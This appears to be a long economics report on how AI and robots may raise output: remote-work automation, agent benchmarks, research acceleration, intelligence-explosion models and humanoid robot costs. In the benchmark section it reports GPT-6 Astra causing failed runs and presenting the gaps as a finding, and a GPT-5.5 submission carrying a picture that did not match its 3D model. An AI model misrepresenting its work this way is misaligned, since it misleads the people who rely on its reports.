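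With 100 times the remote labour, output in this economy would rise about 2.4 times if physical workers stayed where they were. It could not exceed 6.25 times its original level even if every worker in the country moved into building, haulage and nursing. An economist who observed only small changes would measure an average elasticity of about 6.7 and, by putting that into the production function, would predict a 29-fold rise. That prediction is too high because the average elasticity falls below 1 as computer work becomes nearly free and a growing share of income goes to things that still need people on site.

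This objection rules out the tenfold estimate as a forecast for automating computer work alone. Nobody has observed a hundredfold increase in any kind of labour, and the pandemic and wage data cover much smaller changes. The objection doesn't prove that the limit is low, since that depends on how much of what people buy needs physical work. But an elasticity of 0.5 is not a safe lower bound either. Barnett took it from studies of food and other goods, where it was closer to an assumption than a measurement. Models of supply chains often put the elasticity between purchased inputs near zero, and at 0.25 output can rise to at most 1.15 times its starting level if nobody changes jobs.

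Very low values are most plausible in the first few years, before firms have reorganised and workers have retrained. In the longer run, 1.5 to 2.5 times today's output is a reasonable range if AI does all remote work and people still do the physical work. Much larger gains would need robots to do physical work too, or AI research that speeds up technology in general.

### Whether models can do the work yet

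All of these figures assume that AI does every remote task as well as a person. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests that assumption on 240 projects that freelancers on the website Upwork had completed, including product designs, animations, building plans, data analysis and web apps. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took under 11.5 hours and cost $200 or less. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

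The best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8 per cent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Those models are at least a generation old, so the best rate today is probably higher.

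Longer projects were no harder for the agents than short ones. The agents took minutes to do some jobs that take a professional hours, such as coding, but failed at quicker ones such as transcribing music. An analyst therefore can't estimate the automatable share of office work just by counting tasks below a certain length.

Compared with office work as a whole, the projects over-represent design and media, and they leave out anything that requires talking to the client or waiting months to see whether the work succeeded. Many office jobs involve a lot of both, so the index may overstate how close AI is to replacing a manager or an account executive. It may also understate progress in programming and writing, where models are strongest.

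Epoch AI's test of models on its own work is closer to ordinary office work. Researchers gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research planning. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

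*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. The researchers still count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models, set their word limits so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, and then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. The researchers had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

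In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Again, none met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI is a small research group with demanding standards, so other employers might accept more of the work.

An average score can also hide how rarely a model gets every part of a task right. In June Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published results for 91 tasks in which a model must sort through thousands of untidy files and satisfy people who want different things. Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score but met every criterion on only 3 per cent of the tasks.

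One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* is more favourable, rating Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. From a single request, the model worked out how to control a small keyboard without public instructions and wrote six games for it. Asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce its first newsletter. These results are impressive, but they come from a few challenges that one user chose and don't give a success rate. The author also notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

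These tests show that AI could not yet fully automate this work in late 2026, but the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in under a year makes it risky to assume that today's failures will last. So far the failures fit the wider economic data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) covers 12 signs of economic transformation, and seven of them showed no evidence of it in May 2026. Clients are also still paying people for work that involves AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

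### The value of partial automation

AI can save employees a lot of time even when it cannot replace them. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), researchers sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken a person about 90 minutes alone, and Claude cut the time by about 80 per cent.

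PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* explains that the researchers scaled their task-level estimates up to the whole economy by giving more weight to occupations that spend more time on suitable tasks and have larger payrolls. Software development, management, marketing and customer service are among the ten occupations that contribute most. The result is an extra 1.8 percentage points of US labour productivity growth a year for ten years, which would leave output per worker about 20 per cent higher than otherwise.

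Anthropic says this estimate is not a prediction. It leaves out how quickly people adopt AI, which would lower the result, and assumes that models get no better than those of late 2025, which makes the result too low. The time savings are also Claude's guesses, made without data on how long users later spend checking and correcting its answers.

Anthropic later cut its estimate of 1.8 points a year by more than half. Allowing for tasks on which Claude fails lowered it to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, according to the news site The Decoder. Allowing for essential parts of a job that AI can't speed up lowered it further, to between 0.6 and 0.8 points. That is within the OECD's first estimate of 0.4 to 0.9 points, and would make output per worker about 6 to 8 per cent higher after ten years.

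### How many agents, and at what price

However capable AI agents become, the supply of chips limits how many can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million simultaneous agents if they use the most advanced models. Epoch AI notes that the upper figure exceeds the number of workers in the United States.

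A worldwide total of 33 million to 171 million AI agents would still fall far short of the hundredfold increase in remote labour that the tenfold estimate requires. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, and remote tasks take up the equivalent of about 54 million full-time jobs, so a hundredfold increase would mean more than 5 billion digital workers. An agent can run for 168 hours a week rather than 40, so if agents work at human speed, they could do the work of about 140 million to 720 million people. That is 2.6 to 13 times current American remote labour, even if every agent in the world worked for American employers.

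In the production function, that much remote labour raises output to between 1.3 and 1.5 times its starting level at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and to between 1.5 and 4.8 times at an elasticity of 10. The supply of chips therefore limits the gain for the next year or two, even if Barnett is right about substitution. Faster agents would raise these figures, and using some of the chips for training or other purposes would lower them. The same memory could run billions of copies of smaller, more efficient open models, but Mantell and Stewart report that open models struggled even with well-defined tasks in Epoch AI's office test.

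The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22 per cent a year. Epoch AI's figure comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so costs in office work may not fall at the same rate. The best available performance can also become more expensive while older levels get cheaper. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety set a budget of $50 per project for most models but $150 for Fable 5, because its prices were higher.

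If Fable 5 spent all of that allowance and succeeded 15.8 per cent of the time, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in computing, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancer. A client could reduce that cost by giving it only the kinds of project it handles well. If the price fell 13-fold in a year and the success rate stayed the same, the computing cost per acceptable project would be about $73.

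The client would then pay mainly for checking, because someone would have to inspect about six pieces of work to find one good enough to use. AI cannot yet do this checking reliably. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built and tuned on older models passed the work of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 two to three times as often as human evaluators did. One of GPT-5.5's building projects included an attractive picture of a bathroom it had made with an image generator, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model and seeing that the picture did not match it.

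## Scientific research and development

If AI does existing office work more cheaply, output rises until the remaining physical work limits it. Research can raise that limit, because new technology changes what every other worker can produce. This is partly why several heads of AI companies expect AI to matter most in research. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, and three of them are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis has said that AI could cure all diseases and "solve energy". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thinks AI may spread through the whole economy as the transistor did, but he too expects its largest effect to be on science.

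Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for Epoch AI in 2025 that AI would be worth more in ordinary jobs than in research. They accept that a technology that automated all research and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth. But they argue that research contributes less to growth than people assume, and that any AI that could do the whole of a researcher's job could already do most other jobs.

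### What research contributes to growth

Erdil and Barnett break down US growth from 1988 to 2022, when labour productivity rose by 1.9 per cent a year and TFP by 0.8 per cent. Official estimates attribute only 0.2 percentage points of that TFP growth to R&D funded by private firms. Publicly funded R&D is much smaller but probably has larger spillovers, and Erdil and Barnett cite a study by Fieldhouse and Mertens that attributes about another 0.2 points to it. All R&D together therefore accounts for about 0.4 points, half of TFP growth but only a fifth of labour productivity growth. Extra capital per worker accounts for around half of labour productivity growth, and the rest comes from sources such as better management, learning on the job and firms copying each other.

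American firms spend about $1 trillion a year on R&D, and the country invests about $5 trillion in capital. Private R&D accounts for roughly 10 per cent of labour productivity growth and capital for 50 per cent, which is the same one-to-five ratio. Erdil and Barnett take this match as a sign that their accounting is about right.

That check works only if investors receive most of what research is worth, and Erdil and Barnett themselves say that most of the benefit goes to others. Large spillovers support their prediction that AI companies will earn most of their revenue outside research, but also make research spending a poor measure of research's value to the world. In his San Francisco Federal Reserve talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) put the social value of R&D at no less than $5 for every dollar spent.

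The two estimates are hard to reconcile. If public money pays for a quarter of American R&D, the total is about $1.3 trillion a year. A contribution of 0.4 per cent to a $32 trillion economy is worth about $130 billion a year. If that extra output is permanent, it is worth $2.6 trillion today at a discount rate of 5 per cent, or about $2 for each dollar of R&D. A return of $5 would require R&D to add about 1 percentage point to growth each year, which is more than all measured TFP growth. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, it would require about 0.6 points. Either research explains more of TFP growth than Erdil and Barnett allow, or a good part of its value is not counted in GDP, and both explanations are plausible.

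The accounts also count some growth caused by technology as growth caused by capital. Firms buy new machines partly because somebody has invented better ones, and without inventions the return on further machines would fall. In standard growth theory, each point of TFP growth eventually raises labour productivity growth by 1 divided by labour's share of income, once the resulting investment is included. With a labour share of 0.6, R&D's contribution rises from 0.4 points to about 0.7, or from 20 to 35 per cent of labour productivity growth.

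None of this overturns their main comparison. They estimate that 10 per cent more labour of every kind would raise output by about 6 per cent, while 10 per cent more R&D would raise it by about a fifth as much. Even if research drove all TFP growth, as an influential paper by Bloom and colleagues assumes, 10 per cent more R&D would raise output by only 3 per cent. If AI can supply unlimited labour, broad automation is therefore worth more in total than automating R&D alone.

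The answer changes if AI labour is scarce, as it will be while chips limit the number of agents. According to Erdil and Barnett, the United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. A 10 per cent increase in research labour therefore costs a twentieth as much as a 10 per cent increase in all labour, but the gain is only two to five times smaller. After allowing for the third of R&D budgets that goes on things other than labour, an extra dollar of labour adds roughly three to seven times as much to output in research as elsewhere. However, the gain takes years to arrive, and whoever pays for the research keeps only part of it. A profit-seeking firm may therefore use its agents for office work even when society would gain more from using them for research.

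Health is the clearest example of value that GDP does not measure. Jones notes that Americans live about 35 years longer than they did in 1870, but growth accounting doesn't count the extra years themselves as a benefit of research. If AI contributes to research mainly in medicine, an estimate based on GDP will miss most of the benefit, as it would for the HIV drugs discussed earlier.

Income can also be the wrong measure for a government. Research on chips, weapons or AI itself may add little to GDP over a decade but still have great strategic value if it lets a state make something its rivals cannot yet make. Erdil and Barnett compare only economic value, so even if their comparison is correct, it may not identify which use of AI matters most for national power.

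### Whether AI can do a researcher's job

Erdil and Barnett also base their case on the tasks researchers do. Of the 14 tasks O*NET lists for medical scientists, they judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, such as writing grant applications. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The other eight include handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They also had GPT-4.5 label the tasks in 12 research occupations, and it classified much of the work as needing physical presence or complex use of a computer. They concluded that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research.

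Part of this is out of date. Models could not reliably operate a computer in early 2025, but they now carry out long computer tasks, though with the failures that Epoch AI's office tests revealed. People still have to do the physical tasks, which leaves most of a medical scientist's important work with people, while a mathematician has hardly any physical work.

Research also rewards exceptional ability more than most jobs do, because a single excellent idea can be worth more than hundreds of poor ones, which the team can discard. Office work such as payroll depends more on consistency, so a model could become valuable to scientists while it is still too unreliable for that work.

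This applies mainly to proposing ideas, but in carrying them out, one mistake often ruins the whole project. Jones gives the example of a rocket, which fails even if 98 per cent of the system is right. AI will probably take over parts of research well before whole research jobs, so estimates have to account for what happens when AI does some of the tasks and people do the rest.

### How the remaining tasks limit the gain

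*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models progress in a field as the combined result of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. A parameter θ sets how much the weak tasks hold back the rest. At θ = −1, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, progress depends on the harmonic mean of the tasks' productivity. If half the tasks become infinitely productive and the rest don't change, that mean only doubles.

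Jones lets the research team move its budget between people and machines as prices and abilities change. If θ is −1 and machines already do half of the tasks, his formula for the initial gain simplifies to:

> speed-up = 1 ÷ [s × (2 − ρ)/√λ + (1 − s) × ρ]²

Here s is the share of the research budget spent on machines and other non-labour inputs, about a third in the United States. Machines become λ times as productive, and people will still be needed for a fraction ρ of the work they do now.

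Suppose AI takes over half of the researchers' tasks, so ρ is 0.5, and machines become 100 times more productive. The first term in the brackets is 1/3 × 1.5/10, or 0.05. The second is 2/3 × 0.5, or 0.33. Their sum is 0.383, its square is 0.147, and the field advances 6.8 times as fast. The tasks that people still do account for nearly all of the sum, so even with infinitely productive machines the field would advance only 9 times as fast. The table gives other cases.

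| Researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 75% | 8.1 | 20 | 36 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

AI speeds up research far more by taking over more tasks than by getting better at the ones it already does. Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, and at θ = −1 that is impossible until AI has taken over about half of the researchers' tasks. The table's estimates are also high, because they assume that every research machine improves, including microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI makes up only half of the non-labour inputs and takes over no new tasks, infinitely intelligent AI makes research 1.44 times as fast, rather than 2.25 times.

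By Erdil and Barnett's figure, all R&D contributes 0.4 points a year to TFP growth. Research that runs 1.44 times as fast would therefore add about another 0.2 points a year, 2.25 times as fast would add 0.5, and nine times as fast would add 3.2. The 0.5-point gain is about the size of the OECD's first estimate for AI in ordinary work. The 3.2-point gain matches Erdil and Barnett's "few percentage points" for full automation, though it requires near-perfect machines to do only half of researchers' tasks. In each case, all research would have to speed up equally, and factories and hospitals would have to adopt discoveries as fast as laboratories made them. The boost would also fade, since there is economy-wide evidence that each advance takes more effort than the last.

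The value of θ is the weak point. Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated a median of about −1 across hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but they measured how the mix of people in a team affected results, not what happens when machines improve. As further support, Jones notes that statistical software does in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics did not begin to advance at many times its old speed. This is good evidence about tools that do one thing, but it is less useful for general-purpose models, which can move on to the next bottleneck once they have cleared the first.

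### Drugs and materials

The best-known AI successes in science fit the upper rows of Jones's table. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system behind a Nobel Prize in 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins. GNoME, also from DeepMind, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists had known before. Both are specialised systems, so neither is direct evidence of what general-purpose models can do. Each also does only one step of the research. A protein's shape helps a chemist decide where to aim a drug, but someone still has to find a compound that works there without bad side effects and test it in cells, animals and people. Jones expects AlphaFold to help with the discovery of cancer drugs, but not to make it anywhere near ten times faster.

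Finding candidates faster saves little time when testing takes most of it, as in the earlier drug example. AI could do more by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail. If better selection raised the share of candidates that pass their trials from one in ten to two in ten, each successful drug would need half as many trials. The success rate in trials is therefore a better measure of AI's value to medicine than the number of new candidates.

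Measured gains from real laboratories would be more convincing than these examples, but MIT has said that a paper reporting such gains in materials science should be withdrawn from public discourse. The paper, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers at MIT, reported that scientists with AI tools discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. A comment on *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* records that MIT made this statement after an internal review. Estimates that still rely on the 44 per cent figure have lost their basis.

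Broader counts show little acceleration in most of science. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed academic papers posted online up to June. Output had grown fastest in AI itself, and papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. Output per author had risen, but mostly because each paper had more authors. Counts of papers are a poor measure of discovery, and companies do much of the research on drugs and materials in private. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026), by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked at discoveries instead. By August, people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster, but there was no dramatic change in how fast they found better solutions to optimisation problems.

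### What the mathematics results are worth

AI has since advanced further in mathematics. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that after an upgrade, a stronger model solved one question after another that he and his colleagues had long thought about, all in a single chat thread. He writes that nobody could have been sure beforehand that such abilities would appear at that level of the company's main measure of model quality.

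Jones's model helps to explain why this happened in mathematics first. Nearly all mathematical work is thinking, so few other tasks can slow progress, and checking a proof needs no laboratory. The results show that models can do original work of the highest quality, which many people had doubted. So if drug research doesn't speed up in the next few years, the main reason is unlikely to be that models can't reason well enough.

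The proofs are weaker evidence of economic value. A theorem has no price, its author can't stop others from using it, and most theorems have no use in production for decades, if ever. The exceptions are results that reduce a large cost. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI computing infrastructure was 1.4 per cent of US GDP in early 2026. If a new algorithm let the same work run on 10 per cent less equipment, it would save 0.14 per cent of GDP, or about $45 billion a year. A proof that such an algorithm exists is worth far less than that until someone has a version that runs faster on real chips. Most of the 2026 results have probably added almost nothing directly to GDP so far, and their value lies in what the same ability can do in fields closer to production.

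### AI research on AI

AI itself is one such field: it is mostly digital, its results are often easy to measure, and it produces AI that is better at research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which better models expand the effective research workforce, which then produces still better models. If AI could match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of them, compared with the thousands of people it employs now.

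Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with the *returns to research effort*, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If r is 1.5, the next two doublings take about 9.5 and 7.6 months, because the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. If r is 0.8, they take about 14 and 17 months, so progress slows despite full automation. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With no other obstacle, AI progress at those values would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

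That calculation starts from full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period before it, when AI does a growing share of the tasks. In this model, runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips requires two conditions. Models must become capable of new tasks fast enough, or the remaining human tasks will hold back progress. The compute they need per task must also fall fast enough, or the same chips will be spread over more and more tasks. Each condition has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with ranges wide enough that either condition could fail.

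The loop takes off in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. That share ranges from zero where efficiency improves slowest to 85 per cent where it improves fastest. Published estimates of the rate of improvement differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would resolve more of the uncertainty than measuring any other single number. Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a given AI performance falls 13-fold a year does not provide that measurement, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper and sellers accept lower margins, and neither would help a loop that runs on fixed hardware.

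### Whether computing power stops the loop

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running AI researchers, and Tadepalli's model leaves out the experiments. Erdil and Barnett had earlier concluded, much as Tadepalli did, that takeoff is about as likely as not if research effort is all that matters, but they think it unlikely if progress also depends on experiments. Computing power for AI experiments and software efficiency have each grown about three- to fourfold a year, and they suspect that the growth in computing power partly causes the growth in efficiency. If research labour and experiments substitute for each other no better than labour and capital do in American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, and both have equal weight, then unlimited research labour would raise research output at most fivefold.

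The direct evidence is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity twice from data on AI companies. In the basic version, labour and computing power were good substitutes, so the loop could continue without more chips. The second version accounted for the increasing computing power needed to test ideas at the scale of the largest models. Its estimate was about zero, which means that more research labour alone would achieve almost nothing.

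The outcome therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments and may learn to do it better. But Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress came from a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale, which small tests are likely to miss. Pessimists tend to overlook that computing power has grown much faster than research staff for years. If the two are poor substitutes, staff should now be the scarcer input, and automating their work could bring a large gain before chips become the limit. A fivefold rise in research output would be enormous by ordinary standards, even though it is not an explosion.

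Even with plenty of chips, research would still be limited by how much of the work can be done in parallel. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams doing the same research produce one result, so extra researchers help only if the work can be divided. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements in sequence. In AI research, many computations have to wait for earlier ones to finish, and a million AI researchers must avoid repeating each other's work.

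The usual models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once, which rises as tools for coordination improve. If the ceiling rises as fast as the research workforce, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation makes growth faster, but growth does not keep accelerating. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents stop helping. AI agents may well work better in large groups than people do, since they can share their full notes at once, but copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes.

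### Evidence of faster progress in 2026

AI has partly begun to speed up its own development. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR credited about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

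METR called the 80 per cent figure very uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying the details would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary work.

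The gap between individual and company-wide productivity gains is large. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, but even a much smaller individual gain would fit Jones's model, in which the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One of METR's *Notes* calculates that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase would still mean that each researcher is more than twice as productive.

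In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that real research ability is growing much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predict. His criticism of the forecasts is reasonable, but the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months, which is rapid progress.

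OpenAI also gives a rare measure of what researchers think the tools are worth. In October its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over a working year. When asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 30 per cent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. The researchers pay none of these costs themselves, and OpenAI's own cost is below the list price, so the true value could be much lower.

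OpenAI attributes a steep improvement in its base models in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automated research, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Agents did less well in a direct comparison with human work earlier in the year, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved 33-fold. People had needed about $2,500 of work for each further 1 per cent. The best model, Opus 4.8, managed about 1.5 per cent, and two older models made no real improvement, but stronger models have come out since.

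Even reliably doubling the pace of AI research would not double AI's economic value. Suppose it brought forward by one year a model that would eventually make the US economy 6 per cent more productive, a gain worth about $1.9 trillion a year. Each stage of adoption would also come a year sooner, so the total benefit would be a one-time gain of about $1.9 trillion, spread over the years of adoption. The benefit would be smaller if firms were still reorganising around the previous model.

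## Robotics and physical work

People who can't do their jobs from home earn about 54 per cent of American wages, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*. If labour receives 60 per cent of a $32 trillion economy, employers pay those workers about $10 trillion a year. General-purpose robot control, meaning software that lets a robot do many physical tasks without separate programming for each, could take over some of that work.

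The technology is worth much less than $10 trillion, because robots cost money, break down and need people to watch over them. Many of these jobs also involve talking, teaching or making decisions. For small changes, the gain is roughly:

> yearly saving = pay for the tasks robots can do × (1 − robot's cost ÷ person's cost for the same work)

If robots could do a fifth of the work at 70 per cent of the human cost, they would save about $600 billion a year, or 2 per cent of GDP. They would save nothing if they cost as much as people, no matter how many tasks they could do.

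### One robot-hour against one wage

The American company Agility Robotics disclosed planned prices for its humanoid robot, Digit, before a stock market listing. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports a rent of $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus a deployment fee of $25,000. With the fee spread over the five years that Agility expects a robot to last, the total is $107,000 a year.

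*Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026) compares the rent for a Digit robot with the pay of American warehouse workers. The workers' median wage is $18.38 an hour, or about $24 to $28 with taxes and benefits or an agency's markup. A Digit costs about $49 an hour if it works one shift, five days a week, and matches the cost of a worker only at about two shifts.

That comparison assumes that the robot works as fast as a person and needs no help. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese bearing factory where humanoids take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part and a skilled worker takes about 15. The robots succeed more than 98 per cent of the time, which still allows up to 15 failures per robot in an eight-hour shift. If each failure takes two minutes to fix, one person can look after 16 robots at the very most. A fuller calculation is:

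> cost of one human hour's work = (robot cost per working hour + supervision) ÷ robot's speed relative to a person

If Digit is scheduled for two shifts and is out of service for 10 per cent of that time, it works 3,744 hours a year. The robot then costs $28.60 per working hour. Supervision by one worker, who earns $26 an hour and looks after ten robots, adds $2.90, for a total of about $31.50. If Digit works at half human speed, the work a person does in an hour costs $63.

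| Schedule | Half human speed | Three-quarters | Full human speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shift | $120 | $80 | $60 |
| Two shifts | $63 | $42 | $31 |
| Three shifts | $44 | $29 | $22 |

The robot is cheaper than a $26-an-hour worker only if it works three shifts at full human speed. The first column is the closest to current machines. In *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*, Shimel (2026) puts the productivity of the Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech, at 30 to 50 per cent of a person's on selected tasks.

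Cheaper hardware could change this result sooner than faster robots could. The parts for one Digit cost about $150,000, and Agility aims to cut that to $30,000 once it builds 10,000 robots a year. With Agility's figures for installation and servicing, a robot would then cost $24,000 a year instead of $107,000. On two shifts, even at half speed, it would do an hour's human work for about $19. That figure leaves out the seller's profit and the cost of borrowing, and depends on the robot lasting five years. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the German consultancy Roland Berger, estimates that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use.

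Roland Berger projects that a robot will cost about $2 an hour to operate. Agility expects to spend about $15,000 a year servicing each robot, which comes to $3.60 an hour over two shifts a day, excluding the purchase price. The $2 figure therefore requires much cheaper maintenance or nearly continuous work.

Whether a robot is worth buying also depends on the country. *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, cites a Chinese broker's calculation that a humanoid becomes worth buying at 160,000 yuan (about $23,000). Chinese models cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. The broker assumes that a Chinese worker costs 80,000 yuan a year (about $12,000), whereas the American warehouse worker costs roughly $54,000. A robot that replaces one full-time worker therefore saves four to five times as much in labor costs in the United States as in China.

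### What robots were doing in 2026

Factories around the world use 5 million industrial robots and installed more than 600,000 in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most are fixed machines that repeat one job, so we can learn little about general-purpose control from their sales. But general-purpose robots such as humanoids must compete with them. A fixed arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, and humanoids make more sense where products change too often for a factory to keep adapting the arm.

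Humanoids are a far smaller business, and analysts disagree about its size. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, cites the research firm IDC's estimate that makers shipped close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026. About 30 per cent went into real-world work, and most of the others went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a total of 19,100, with over 70 per cent in industrial and commercial applications. The two counts probably define useful work differently. Based on these figures, roughly 7,500 to 13,000 new humanoids were put to work in those six months.

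The best-documented trials each cover one narrow task. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, the Figure 02 robot loaded 90,000 metal parts in 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that humanoids slow down or stop when a part or its position changes, and that no company has published evidence of a factory deployment paying for itself. Digit has moved more than 100,000 boxes at a warehouse in Georgia, which Sellers calls a small volume for a large distribution centre. At the Chinese bearing factory, about a dozen robots together worked around 1,000 hours in a year, roughly half as many as one full-time employee.

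Success rates fall sharply outside prepared workplaces. In September, Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A robot that fails in almost half of its attempts can't replace a cleaner, but the rise from 9 to 56 per cent came from better training data, which suggests that the mechanical parts were not the main obstacle.

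Videos of robots are poor evidence of what they can do. MERICS warns that the robots shown are often following a fixed program or being controlled remotely by a person. The most useful number for estimating their value would be how often a person has to step in per hour of paid work, but companies seldom publish it.

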